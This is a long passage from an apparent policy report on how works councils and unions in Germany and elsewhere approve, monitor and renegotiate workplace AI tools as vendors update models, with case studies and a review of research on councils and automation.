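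In November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. The ruling established that the AI clause was enforceable and that a newsroom cannot avoid its own standards by leaving the writing to software. But it came about 15 months after the convention, long after readers had seen the summaries. If the tool had needed a German council's agreement, the council could have asked for an injunction before the first summary appeared. American unions can sometimes get a court to preserve the status quo during arbitration, but judges rarely grant this, and most contracts bar strikes while the contract is in force. When a company uses a tool for only a few evenings, an arbitrator's finding of breach a year later is a weak deterrent unless the remedy is expensive.

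The union at the South Korean carmaker Hyundai relies more on its ability to stop production. In January 2026 Hyundai showed the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot built by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and said it would start using the robots at its factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028. Later that month the union told its members that no robot would enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management. It feared large job losses because robots can work around the clock without wages.

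The law has since moved somewhat in the union's favour. An amendment in force since March 2026 extends lawful industrial disputes in South Korea to management decisions that affect working conditions. The union can thus threaten a far more expensive delay than a German works council, which is legally barred from calling a strike. Its refusal also covers job losses, which German co-determination leaves out.

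However, the threat only applies where the union has members. The first factory on Hyundai's list is in Georgia, where the Korean union does not represent the staff. Hyundai can test and improve the robots there, then return to the Korean plants with proof that they work. By then it may also be able to move production to Georgia, so a strike in Korea would cost it less. The union would probably gain more from an agreement on jobs and retraining before 2028 than from a refusal afterwards.

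These procedures put the final decision in very different hands.

| | Who can override the refusal | What the group can gain by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, works council | Conciliation board | Months of delay and new terms |
| France, works committee | The employer | Up to two months, or a suspension if the employer skipped the procedure |
| Netherlands, works council | A judge, on narrow grounds | A complete stop if the refusal is reasonable |
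| Politico, journalists' union | The employer, after notice and bargaining | An arbitrator's finding that the employer broke the contract |
| Hyundai, factory workers' union | Nobody, though the employer can build elsewhere | Whatever the threat of a strike is worth |

### The German dispute over speed

In early July 2026, Germany's governing coalition agreed on 34 measures for growth and jobs. According to the federal government's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung*, companies should be able to introduce software, updates and other technical equipment more easily and quickly, "in line with" the works council's co-determination rights. The coalition did not say how, but asked employers and unions to propose ways to make their cooperation easier and faster, for example through changes to the Works Constitution Act.

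Lawyers for employers welcomed the prospect of reform. Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026) notes that the monitoring clause often creates considerable administrative work and can delay digital projects, and that reform could bring meaningful relief. But the firm noted that there was no draft law yet and expected changes only in the medium term.

In the same programme, the coalition plans to treat applications to federal authorities as approved after four months unless the authority reports a special need to examine them. It proposed no such rule for works councils. The difference is justified, because a silent authority has usually not dealt with the application yet, whereas a council that has not signed may disagree with the employer. At the call centre, a four-month limit would have expired in week 17, three weeks before the board first met, and management would have got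 the ranking by waiting.

The employers' federation BDA published its own proposals in September. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, the federation considers co-determination on matters such as new work equipment and health protection often sluggish, and complains that it holds back necessary changes "in a dangerous way". It wants employers to be able to act provisionally in urgent cases, and it wants deadlines for participation and agreement. For plant closures and mass redundancies, an employer could decide alone once a deadline had passed, and the works council could only review the decision afterwards. The BDA also wants works councils to be smaller, with fewer members released from their ordinary work.

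Deadlines are an old demand. The BDA's *Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit* (2021) pointed to a rule, in force between 1996 and 1998, that limited such procedures to three months, including time at the conciliation board. The federation wanted similar limits throughout the Act but accepted that the council must have enough time to examine a plan.

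That precedent is weaker than it looks. The rule concerned major operational changes, which a council can negotiate over but cannot prevent. When the three months ran out, the council lost the chance to keep negotiating, whereas under the monitoring clause it would lose its power to withhold agreement. An employer could bring this about by conceding nothing until the deadline.

IG Metall replied the next day. André Arenz, the board member responsible for co-determination, announced "bitter resistance" to anyone who portrays works councils as a luxury or a nuisance, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. He argued that companies with co-determination do better work and have better prospects, and that works councils prevent managers from making decisions alone at the workforce's expense. The union also wants to modernize the Act, but with more co-determination.

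IG Metall does not oppose AI as such. Its guide for works councils, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, calls the technology necessary to strengthen Germany as a place to do business, but also warns of its risks. The union's Detmold branch commented point by point on the coalition's programme in *Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026). It calls involving both sides sensible and says it is open to modern solutions, as long as the initiative does not reduce the rights of employees or their councils. It places the main responsibility on employers.

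Unions and employers had set out their positions well before the summer. In February, DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) called for new and clear rules on AI, including co-determination, while conceding that reliable studies of AI's effects on employees and companies are rare. vbw's *Flexibilisierung der Personalarbeit* (2026), from the Bavarian business association, opposed any extension of co-determination. Südwesttextil's *Modernisierung der betrieblichen Mitbestimmung* (2026), from the textile employers of south-western Germany, also opposed it and warned that an initiative to widen works councils' rights over employee data and digital technology would bring more bureaucracy and legal uncertainty.

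The opposition party Die Linke considers the existing rights too weak. Its parliamentary motion from May, *Zwingende Mitbestimmungsrechte des Betriebsrats ausbauen* (Ince, Wissler and colleagues, 2026), describes compulsory co-determination as employees' democratic counterweight to the structural dominance of capital. On this view, delay is part of the purpose, because employees have little bargaining power if they can't block a decision.

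People who want stronger councils can also want faster procedures. A paper before the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, proposes letting the conciliation board deal with selected legal questions as well. It would also let councils bring in an expert without the employer's prior agreement, though an employer that objected could go to the board. At present the two sides can spend weeks arguing about the expert before anyone looks at the software. Employers would probably dislike the second proposal because of the cost, but it addresses their complaint about slowness.

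### What faster procedures would change

The coalition had left the details to employers and unions. By December 2026 the employers' confederation BDA and the union confederation DGB had a joint paper on the opportunities of AI, but it did not settle co-determination. Their disagreement is easy to understand when the proposals are applied to the call centre.

If management had a provisional right to decide in urgent cases, it could switch on the ranking in week 10 and leave it on until the board ruled. The delay would no longer cost it €83,000, so it would have to pay only the board's fees of €46,400. The council would keep all its formal rights but lose almost two thirds of its bargaining power. Supervisors would also have seen 18 weeks of rankings by the time the board forbade them, and would still know who came last.

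Much would depend on who decides what is urgent. The Act already allows employers to hire or transfer somebody provisionally before a dispute with the council is settled. Employers must tell the council at once, and if the council disputes the urgency, they must go to court within three days or drop the measure. A similar rule for software would be less drastic than the BDA's critics fear, provided that management could use the system only in ways it can undo. The drafting assistant might qualify if nobody could open its logs and the company deleted them after a negative ruling, but a system that ranks people by name would not.

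The employers have a point about the delay. In the example, ten of the 18 weeks pass before the board first discusses the ranking, because the two sides argue about the chair and then wait for a free date. A standing board, or a chair named in advance in the framework agreement, would save most of that time. Parliament could require either one in larger companies and set a deadline for the board's first meeting. This would shorten the delay without giving the decision to either side, but it would also make a refusal less disruptive for management, so the council could gain less by threatening one. A union that defends co-determination for its results rather than the delay should be able to accept that.

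Some parts of the reform do not divide the BDA and IG Metall. The BDA wants electronic elections and virtual meetings for works councils, and IG Metall wants simpler elections. In a resolution on works councils' rights, the Bundesrat (2025), the chamber that represents the federal states, raised questions that go beyond speed, including some about the rules on major operational changes. Those rules matter more than the monitoring clause for a chatbot that replaces half the agents.

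### The planned EU law

The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act, which could bring common rules on AI and algorithmic management to workplaces in all member states. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the end of 2026. Before making the proposal, the Commission has to consult European employers' organisations and unions twice, and they can choose to negotiate their own agreement instead. A proposal would not give employees any new rights until the European Parliament and the national governments adopted it as law.

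The preparatory work for an EU law on algorithmic management points to consultation. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law requiring employers to inform employees about such systems, consult their representatives on new ones that affect pay or working time, and keep humans in charge of important decisions. It did not ask for a rule that employers need the representatives' consent.

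In *AI at work*, a position paper from February 2026, the German employers' federation BDA urged the EU to "foster innovation instead of new legislation".

A right of consent would also be harder to adopt across the EU than a right of consultation. Under the EU treaties, a qualified majority of governments can adopt minimum rules on informing and consulting workers, but rules on co-determination need the agreement of every government. A single country could therefore prevent an EU-wide consent requirement. Member states may keep stricter rules of their own, so the nine at the call centre would keep their existing rights. In a country without such rules, an EU consultation requirement could give agents a hearing before management introduces a ranking, but management could still introduce it over their objections.

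## Keeping consent valid when the model changes

Suppose the call centre's management and works council have tested an assistant and signed an agreement on it. A month later, the vendor could replace the model inside it, add a feature or change a setting without renaming the product. The agreement would still apply, even though the council had never examined the changed assistant.

### Why approval goes stale

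Companies used to buy a version of a program, install it and keep it for years. *IT mitbestimmen in dynamischen Unternehmenswelten* (Bargmann 2023), a study for the Hans Böckler Foundation, describes how "evergreen" software ended this. Customers now pay for a subscription and the vendor installs the updates, usually with a new version of each application twice a year. The vendor announces its plans, but customers learn only a few weeks beforehand which changes will really go live. The vendor tells only the administrators, so the personnel department, which used to inform the works council, no longer has the information. Bargmann, who advises works councils, concludes that an agreement on such software is never really finished.

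AI models can change much faster than twice a year. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), an article by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Google released four models in seven weeks. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, gives the release dates as 30 September 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon, 10 November for Carbon, 12 November for Hydrogen and 18 November for Neon. Few customers will have used all four, which differ in price and speed, but Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app, and the app kept its name. If an employer and a works council had started talks about the app on the day Argon came out and needed ten weeks, like the two sides in the call-centre timeline, Google would have replaced the model before they could sign.

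A new model can behave differently even when its overall score hardly changes. Artificial Analysis gives Neon 61 points on its general index and Carbon 60, but Neon produces about 15% more output per task. The two also differ on GDP.pdf, which the firm uses to test visual reasoning. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and at "high" Neon scored 33.4% on this test, against 28.4% for Carbon. At the next setting up, Neon's overall score rose slightly, but its GDP.pdf score fell to 28.0%. A vendor that changed the default setting could therefore raise a product's average score while making it worse at a task the call centre depends on, without changing the model.

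New connections between systems cause a different problem. In an example from Bargmann, an employer has one works agreement on its SAP business software and another on its sales system. A tool such as Microsoft's Power BI can combine data from both, and neither agreement covers what the combination reveals. Employees can also use a vendor's building kit to automate their own tasks. Few of them have read these agreements, and the works council usually doesn't find out what they have built.

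### Smart Reports on employees' chats

In October 2026 Anthropic made a feature generally available that lets employers analyse how staff use Claude, its AI assistant. According to Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026), the reports show what a team gets done with Claude and what that work costs. Anthropic's guide for administrators, *Get started with smart reports*, explains the procedure. An authorised user chooses a team, a period of up to 28 days and the products to cover. Claude then reads a sample of the team's transcripts, groups them by type of work and gives the cost of each group. Opening a group shows its sessions in order of cost, each with a date and a one-paragraph summary. A section called "Inefficiencies" counts the sessions that produced nothing usable and those that were personal or off-topic.

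InternetUA's *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the feature off by default both during its trial and after its general release. A second switch, also off by default, lets viewers see names, and the software logs each time someone reveals them. Users cannot ask about restricted topics, which include health, union activity and harassment complaints, and the reports contain no summaries of chats that Claude recognises as involving them. Anthropic says employers should not use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions.

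Those safeguards are real, but a works council that agreed to Claude as a writing assistant did not agree to let it read and summarise the chats for management. Hiding names also gives little protection in a small team. If only one of five colleagues prepares tenders, their team leader will know who wrote a chat about one. Customers can let team leaders run reports on their own groups, and team leaders are the most likely to recognise someone from a summary.

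The Austrian trade union federation (ÖGB) responded on 6 November with *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026), in which its digitalisation expert Sebastian Klocker warned that employers might well use such tools to monitor and rate their staff. He said a vendor's assurance to the contrary is a reason to look closely. He listed the recording of people's performance through their work equipment among the controls that need a works agreement under Austria's human dignity rule. By that standard, reports that reveal names would very probably need one.

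ÖGB also demands that employers involve works councils before they buy software. That is good advice for a new product, but it would not have helped companies that already had Claude when Smart Reports arrived, because their councils needed a right that applies after the purchase.

### What German law requires after an update

The German monitoring clause covers the "introduction and use" of a technical device. In *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022), a decision on Microsoft's Office 365, the Bundesarbeitsgericht treated the two as inseparable. The company's central works council had agreed to Office 365 in April 2019. The local council of a distribution centre with about 2,000 employees then claimed its own say, at least over some programs, such as Teams. It lost because a central administrator could produce usage reports and logs on employees at every site.

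The case was about which council is responsible, and the judges did not say when an update needs fresh consent. But under their reasoning, the council's right covers the use of the software as well as its introduction, so the council keeps that right after agreeing to the first version. And if the central council was responsible for the package, it should normally be responsible for later changes too.

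The employer should get agreement before any update that lets the software record more about employees, evaluate the records in a new way or show them to more people, as it would for a new system. A security patch that does none of this needs no agreement. Under the court's capability test, switching on Smart Reports would almost certainly require consent, whatever Anthropic says about their purpose. It is less clear whether the employer needs consent while the feature is available but off. A council could argue that it does, because an administrator can turn the feature on at any time. The two sides can avoid that dispute by stating in the agreement that the feature stays off.

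The clause gives much weaker protection when the vendor swaps the model. Suppose a new model scores elderly callers' conversations more harshly but records the same data as before, so its capability to monitor agents has not grown. The nine could still fairly argue that management is evaluating calls by a new method. They would have almost no case if the new model started putting false cancellation deadlines in emails, although this would harm both customers and agents.

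The employer and the works council can close this gap in the works agreement, within limits. The Federal Labour Court allows a works council to set rules for future cases, but not to give up the substance of its right by leaving the decision to the employer. A clause that lets management decide which updates matter would therefore be risky, and it would be much safer to list the changes that need fresh consent.

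### Why the council cannot negotiate every change

The most cautious rule would require fresh consent for every version. Suppose the call centre uses four AI tools, each tool changes 12 times a year, and the two sides need three weeks to negotiate each change. The figures are invented, but the result doesn't depend on their being exact:

4 tools × 12 changes × 3 weeks = 144 weeks of negotiation a year.

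Three pairs of negotiators would have to work almost without a break. Each tool would be under negotiation for 36 weeks of the year, and the agents could not use it during those weeks unless the vendor let customers keep the old version.

Most changes are probably small. If only one in ten is material, meaning large enough to require fresh consent, the two sides have to negotiate 4.8 changes a year, which takes 14.4 weeks. But somebody has to decide which changes are material, and will make mistakes. If they misclassify a fifth of the material changes as minor, about one a year takes effect without the council's consent. Works councils serve for four years, so this would happen nearly four times per term.

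The sorters could reduce that risk by treating doubtful cases as material. If they also sent one in ten of the 43 or so minor changes to negotiation, the workload would rise by about 13 weeks, to 27. Sorting all 48 changes at half a day each would add almost five working weeks. The total would still be far less than 144 weeks, and a few unnecessary negotiations are worth accepting to avoid missing a feature that ranks people.

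In a submission to the Bundestag, BVAU, an association of in-house employment lawyers, argued for changing the law so that the monitoring clause no longer applies to software that is merely capable of monitoring, citing the mass of updates and upgrades. This would reduce the number of negotiations, but an employer could then introduce Smart Reports without consent by pointing to Anthropic's statement about their purpose.

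### Six remedies

The remedies catch different kinds of change. The table shows whether each one catches Smart Reports and a swap of the underlying model that leaves every feature unchanged.

| Remedy | Smart Reports | Swap of the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for every version | Caught | Caught, if the vendor announces it | Far too much work |
| Framework agreement with additions | Caught, if the general rules restrict monitoring | Usually passes | General rules can be vague |
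| Test for material change, with notice and a review period | Caught, if somebody classifies it correctly | Depends on the definition | Mistakes in sorting |
| Approval by use | Caught, because analysing staff is a new use | Passes | Ignores how well the system works |
| New features off by default | Caught | Passes, because there is usually no switch | Administrators can turn features on |
| Expiry date | Caught, but perhaps months late | Caught, but perhaps months late | Harm continues until the date |

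A framework agreement saves work because the two sides negotiate the common rules only once. Bargmann describes several versions. The city of Hamburg has a kit of standard clauses that the two sides combine for each system. Schaeffler, a large supplier of car and industrial parts, has general rules for many systems, with detailed limits on monitoring. It also links the council's involvement to the company's register of data processing, which is useful because European data protection law already requires most companies to keep such a register up to date.

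Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, comes closest to approval by use. Its framework agreement on digital communication and collaboration covers functions and tasks rather than particular products, because the products change so often. For the call centre, this would mean approving "drafting emails that an agent checks before sending" without naming the assistant. The agreement would still apply after a rebranding, and management could not extend it to a new use. But it would also still apply after a change to a model that makes twice as many mistakes, because the use would be the same.

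A test for material change can deal with that if "material" is well defined. Brenscheidt advises employers to renegotiate material changes, and to notify the council of all others and give it a fixed period for review. He warns that otherwise each retrained model could set off another round of talks and the deployment timetable could collapse. He doesn't define "material", though, which is the hard part. Universitätsklinikum Heidelberg's *Rechte/Beteiligung des Betriebsrats*, an annex to the hospital's works agreement, is more specific. The employer must inform the council before each new release, and the full procedure applies if the release introduces new applications. New interfaces with other systems also need the council's agreement, which would cover the combination of SAP and sales data. A new model inside an existing application would probably require only notice.

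Keeping new features off by default is easy and effective when the vendor provides a switch. Anthropic provides two for Smart Reports. The council should be able to check these switches and read the log of who has revealed names, because a single administrator can otherwise undo the arrangement. A limit that the vendor set for commercial reasons is much less reliable. For example, each customer could run ten free reports a month during the trial phase of Smart Reports, but this limit was part of a price plan, so a council could not have relied on it to keep monitoring rare.

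Expiry dates lead to a review of changes that everyone has overlooked, but the review comes late. If permission runs for 12 months and a harmful change is equally likely at any time, the change will last six months on average before the next review. At the earlier rate, renewing permission for all four tools annually would take 12 weeks of negotiation a year, and renewing it every three months would take 48. A short term therefore makes sense only for the riskiest function. The draft agreement for the call centre sets an expiry date only on permission for the scoring.

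None of the easy remedies catches both test cases quickly. The call centre could combine separate approval for each use with new features off by default, which would stop Smart Reports, and add a test for changes in the model. An annual expiry date for the scoring would be a backstop.

### Deutsche Telekom's "agile" agreements

Deutsche Telekom, Germany's former state telephone company, has gone further than most with a procedure of this kind. Its works council used to negotiate a separate agreement for each new digital tool. Bargmann (2022) reports in *Gute IT digital mitbestimmen* that negotiating this way worked less and less well, because councils often received the information too late, the documents were too long and detailed, and processing them took too much time.

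The company and its group works council therefore agreed on common rules for planning, introducing, using and modifying IT systems. The current version dates from March 2021. In October 2022 they added an "AI Manifesto", which despite its name is an agreement between the two sides. Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues explain in *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (2024) that it bars Telekom from using AI to monitor employees' performance or analyse their emotions. Only people may make personnel decisions with serious consequences, and employees can ask for a review of any system's conclusions that affect them personally. These rules apply to every system, so the two sides no longer negotiate them each time.

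For each new system, management informs the council as early as possible, and a profile records what the system does. The council checks the profile against the common rules. If the system complies, the council closes the profile and the existing agreement applies. If it doesn't, the two sides negotiate only the points where it departs from the rules. They run the procedure in Jira, a project management program, so each profile moves through fixed steps. In these "agile" agreements, the basic rules stay the same and the additions change.

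The amount of scrutiny depends on the harm a system could do. The works council uses five levels:

| Level | Type of system | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no potential for harm | No separate rules |
| 2 | Reduces employees' freedom to decide | Duties of transparency and a risk assessment |
| 3 and 4 | Could use sensors to detect and process behaviour | Approval in advance, or a ban |
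| 5 | Could monitor behaviour or performance, with consequences for pay | The council rejects it, and management cannot introduce it without consent |

The council can accept part of a level 5 system if an evaluation rules out the monitoring. Call scoring with bonuses would start at level 5 and might move to a lower level if the vendor could remove the ranking. The drafting assistant would probably start much lower. Level 1 is consistent with Germany's broad monitoring clause because the council has already consented in the common rules, which prohibit monitoring.

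The procedure suits AI because the council sees an AI system as continually learning and its introduction as having no fixed end. Management must provide plans for checking the model's quality in operation, depending on the level of risk. The council can also demand an extra check if there are signs that someone is using a system in breach of the agreement. That extra check depends on somebody noticing the signs, and a vendor's change to the model does not automatically reopen a closed profile.

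Haipeter and colleagues drew mainly on the agreements and on interviews with works council members, who said they had rarely needed their veto, and often only because of a misunderstanding. This may be because the two sides solve problems early, or because the profiles miss problems. The study does not report how much faster approvals have become or how many updates the council has reviewed. A year after the Manifesto, the two sides were still learning how to use it.

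Telekom also has advantages that few employers share. Almost 80% of its staff belong to a union, and the group works council has its own IT committee. The company develops some of its AI itself, so the people who change a system may work for the same employer as the council. Haipeter and colleagues expect employee representatives to have much less influence when a company buys its AI. Siemens, the industrial manufacturer, also develops AI and describes its applications on "AI cards", but in 2023 its works council was still reacting to systems after they were introduced.

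Telekom has since introduced Eightfold, an AI-based personnel management system, which is a harder test of the company's approach. Bargmann (2025) reports in *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* that vacancies had taken so long to fill that outside applicants looked elsewhere. An outside company supplies Eightfold, and a small change in how the system matches people to jobs could affect many careers without adding a new feature.

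### Who decides what is material

No one party should decide alone whether a change is minor. The employer usually hears of a change first and has an interest in calling it minor. The works council has an interest in calling it major if it wants bargaining power, and it has little time to read 48 sets of release notes. The vendor knows most about what changed, but it writes for administrators and wants customers to adopt the new version.

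The call centre could let management classify each change and give the council ten working days to object. The change would stay off during that period where the product allows it. If the council objected, the two sides would negotiate as they would over a new system. They could also name a neutral expert in advance to settle disputes about classification within a week, so that these disputes did not take longer than negotiating the change itself. At Telekom, a joint group of experts from management and the works council helps develop the standards for assessing risks, which should reduce such disputes.

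A list of material changes leaves less to argue about than a general definition. For the call centre, a change would count as material if it did any of the following:

- recorded new data about agents, or kept existing data for longer
- let more people see the data, or made it easier to identify someone
- connected the assistant to another system that holds data about staff
- added a use that the agreement does not mention
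- changed a setting on which the agreement relies
- replaced the model that scores calls
- moved a result in the agreed tests by more than a fixed amount.

Replacing the model that drafts emails is not on the list. It would count only if the test results changed, because an agent checks every email. The two sides therefore don't have to negotiate each time the vendor releases a model that writes slightly better.

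The person who receives the vendor's notices needs to have the list. Because the personnel department no longer gets these notices, the agreement could require the administrator to forward each one to the council on the day it arrives. Management could also ask the vendor for 30 days' notice of new models, features and defaults, though a customer with 400 staff may not have the bargaining power to get it.

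The council can check the sorting by re-examining some of the changes that management called minor. In the earlier example, management would label about 44 changes a year as minor, one of them wrongly. If the council picked 11 at random, it would have only a one-in-four chance of finding the mislabelled one. It would do better to start with changes that involve data, access or defaults. Unions and employers' associations could also share the work, because thousands of customers receive the same update. A joint review could establish what an update does, and each council would then need to consider only how its own employer uses the product.

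### Changes that no release note mentions

Sorting fails if nobody knows anything has changed. A vendor may adjust a model without announcing it, or announce "improved quality" when the new version is better for most customers but worse for this call centre. Some products also route each question to one of several models, so the vendor's description of "the model" may be incomplete.

The easiest check is for the administrator to save a copy of all settings once a month and compare it with the previous copy. New switches and changed defaults would show up even if nobody had read the notice. The company could also ask the vendor to record which model version produced each answer. If the company builds its own tool on a vendor's model, it can often choose a fixed version, at least until the vendor retires it.

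The two sides can detect changes in behaviour by giving the system the same test repeatedly. The draft agreement provides for a test on 200 calls every six months, which is too infrequent if a vendor can replace a model after seven weeks. It would be better to test the system on one fixed set of calls every month and after each announced change. People would have to rate the calls only once. The call centre should not keep real recordings indefinitely, because they contain customers' personal data, but staff could re-enact typical calls with invented customers.

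Scoring the same calls each month makes small shifts easier to see. Suppose that 50 of them involve elderly customers, and that the monthly change in score varies from call to call with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the average change is 10 divided by the square root of 50, or about 1.4 points. A measured drop of three points would be unlikely to be chance, and if the new model really rated these calls five points lower, the two sides would detect it more than nine times in ten. Language models can also score the same call differently each time, so the two sides should run the test twice before anything changes, to learn how much the scores normally vary.

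Rare mistakes are harder to find this way. If the old model invented a cancellation deadline in one email out of 100 and the new one does so in three, a set of 50 questions will typically produce one or two invented deadlines, too few to show that the new model is worse. The agents would probably notice sooner, because they check every draft. Management could count how many drafts all the agents together rewrite each day, and a sudden jump in the total would suggest a change in the model. The count must not identify individual agents, or it would become a way to monitor them.

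A test account can also miss a change that the vendor first releases to only some users. The agents therefore need a simple way to report odd behaviour, and somebody on the council has to read the reports.

If a test reveals a harmful change, neither side can usually bring the old model back, so the agreement has to specify in advance what management must do instead. In the call centre, management would stop the scoring, which the agents can work without. It could keep the email drafting but have a colleague check every message until the vendor explained or fixed the fault. The extra checks would take time, which would give management a good reason to press the vendor.

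## What the evidence says the gate catches and costs

The call centre spends time and money on negotiations, tests and monthly checks. Whether they are worth it depends on what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe in a single workplace. If the council keeps the ranking switched off, no agent loses a bonus because of a wrong score, so there is no incident to count. Researchers therefore compare many workplaces, some with works councils and some without.

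Comparing workplaces that have councils with those that don't can easily mislead, because they differ in other ways. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) reports that 43% of the German plants that had recently started using robots had a works council in 2018, compared with 24% of the manufacturing plants that had never used them. This doesn't mean that councils encourage robots, because large plants are more likely to have both, and the typical new user had about 86 employees while the typical non-user had about 24.

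Researchers can control for a firm's size, but not for every difference between firms with and without works councils. A capable manager may choose better software and also get on well with the council, which would make councils look more useful than they are. Or employees may elect a council because they fear a badly planned reorganisation, which would make councils look harmful. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer concluded in their survey of the research that the effects of works councils remain an open question, because researchers lacked a case where an outside event abruptly changed which firms have one.

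### What happened when factories bought robots

Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker come closest to solving this problem, though for industrial robots, not AI. They linked a yearly survey of German plants to their workers' official employment records. The 2019 survey asked about robots, so they could identify the plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They followed production workers aged 25 to 60 with at least two years at the plant, from four years before the robots arrived to three years after.

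The study paired each worker at a robot-adopting plant with a similar worker at a plant without robots. The two workers had the same sex, contract type, industry and broad occupation, and similar pay and experience. Either both plants had a works council or neither did. This gave a sample of 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

Their main estimate is a difference between two differences:

effect of the council = (change at robot plants − change at other plants, with a council) − (change at robot plants − change at other plants, without a council)

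If workers at plants with councils are always less likely to leave, that alone does not affect the estimate, because the first bracket compares them only with other workers who have a council. The formula isolates what changes when the robots arrive.

The economists had to compare plants directly on productivity, training and robot use, adjusting for size, industry, age and the share of highly qualified staff.

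| Outcome | Difference where there is a works council | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Still at the same plant after robots arrive | About 4 percentage points more likely | Matched workers |
| In work anywhere, aged 55 or over | About 2 points more likely | Matched workers |
| Pay of production workers who stay | No clear difference | Matched workers |
| Pay of routine manual workers who stay | About 3.5% higher | Matched workers |
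| Share of staff in training around the robots' arrival | 14.5 points higher, against about 5 before | Plants |
| Value added per worker after adoption | About 30% higher, against about 12% before | Plants |
| Robots per worker | No clear difference | Plants |
| Likelihood of adopting robots | No clear difference | Plants |

Four points is a large effect, because only about 12% of the workers had left their plant after three years. Routine workers' pay differed because plants without councils cut it, while pay at plants with councils stayed roughly constant. Without a council, older workers' chance of having any job fell by around three points after the robots came, whereas younger workers who left usually found another job.

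Councils affected retention only where employers could easily find replacements. Where labour was scarce, plants kept their workers with or without a council. A call centre that struggles to recruit agents would therefore probably keep most of them even without a council, and a council would matter more in a region with high unemployment.

Part of this security came from hiring fewer people from outside the plant. Around the time the robots arrived, plants with councils hired about seven fewer people in the first half of the year than comparable plants without them; the average plant hired 14 in that period. Total employment did not differ. Plants with councils relied more on their existing staff, which favors the workers who vote in council elections over job seekers, who have no vote.

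### How far the robot study proves cause

The retention estimate is causal only if the other changes that coincide with buying robots are similar at plants with and without councils. But plants with councils might tend to buy robots when orders are growing, and plants without them when they need to cut costs. Workers would then keep their jobs more often at plants with councils even if the councils had no effect.

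Findeisen and colleagues checked for this. Allowing for different trends at large and small plants barely changed the results. When they allowed for investment in property, a sign of expansion, or in information technology, the estimated effect on retention built up more slowly and ended up larger but less precise. They found no worrying differences between the paired workers before the robots arrived. These checks make a purely accidental result unlikely, but they cannot rule out unrecorded differences in management.

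The number of workers also overstates the strength of the evidence, because thousands of workers shared a few hundred employers, and a single decision by a plant's management could affect hundreds of them at once. The economists calculated their margins of error by pairs of workers rather than by plant, so those margins may be too narrow.

The results on productivity are weaker, and the three economists present the plant comparisons as descriptive, not causal. The 30% gap after adoption is clearly different from zero. But the earlier gap, estimated at 12%, could have been anything from roughly minus 17% to plus 52%. The regressions measure the gap in each period separately, so they do not establish that it grew.

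The claim that councils lead to better robots depends on an indirect measure, the share of robots kept behind a safety fence. That share was about 17 percentage points higher at plants with councils, and fenced robots are usually bigger and more productive. But German works councils also have a say over health protection, so they might have insisted on the fences, in which case the measure would partly reflect caution.

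Employers care most about whether councils reduce adoption. In a sample of almost 12,000 plants, 1.6% had newly adopted robots. After adjusting for other differences between plants, the share was 0.4 percentage points lower in plants with a council, with a margin of error from about 1.2 points lower to 0.4 points higher. The study therefore found no reliable evidence that councils reduce robot adoption, but it cannot rule out a substantial reduction.

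The study also does not isolate the effect of the power to withhold consent. German works councils have rights over dismissals, transfers and restructuring too, and these probably explain much of the effect on jobs. The monitoring clause may not even require agreement for a robot behind a fence. The result is good evidence that a body with several strong rights can protect workers during automation, but much weaker evidence that a country could achieve the same by requiring consent only for monitoring software.

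### More monitoring where workers have representatives

In *Contested Transparency*, Belloc, Burdin and colleagues (2023) found that management was more likely to use data analytics to monitor employees' performance in workplaces with employee representation. They used a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 workplaces in 28 European countries.

Larger workplaces might have more of both representation and monitoring, so the four economists also used the fact that many countries' rules on representation start to apply at a certain number of employees. Workplaces just below and just above such a threshold should be similar in most other respects, so a sudden difference in monitoring between them probably comes from representation. The economists again found more monitoring above the threshold. This design is stronger than a simple comparison, but other legal duties may begin at the same size, and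 the result applies mainly to workplaces close to the threshold.

Their explanation is that many people work less willingly when they feel watched, which reduces what an employer gains from monitoring. Representatives make monitoring more expensive, because management has to negotiate, and less powerful, because they restrict what it may do with the data. But those restrictions also make employees resent monitoring less. If resentment falls enough, an employer gains more from monitoring with representatives than without them.

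The draft agreement for the call centre fits this account. Agents might sabotage a system that ranks them and sets their bonuses, but tolerate one that only a trainer can see. Both would count as monitoring in the survey, so the results show that representation does not prevent monitoring, but not whether it makes monitoring milder. Most of the 28 countries also give representatives weaker rights than Germany does, so the study is more about having a voice than about consent.

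A comparison of American and European firms seems to point the other way, but consent requirements can explain at most part of the difference between them. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that directs or assesses staff. According to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, published by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, 55% of American firms monitored workers' conversations, against 6% in Europe. Such monitoring is almost exactly what the call centre wants to buy. But Europe also has strict data protection law, and the European countries in the survey include France, where an employer needs only to consult.

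### The OECD's experiment in three factories

An experiment can avoid the selection problem by changing one thing and holding the rest constant. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD working paper, tried this with workers at three German manufacturing firms. They used a simulated algorithmic management system whose design could be changed to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how the system should operate.

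The groups agreed on a design that improved job quality, and they judged that it also preserved the firm's productivity gains. That judgement is much weaker evidence than a count of finished parts or errors in real production, and people who have just negotiated a compromise have a reason to believe it will work.

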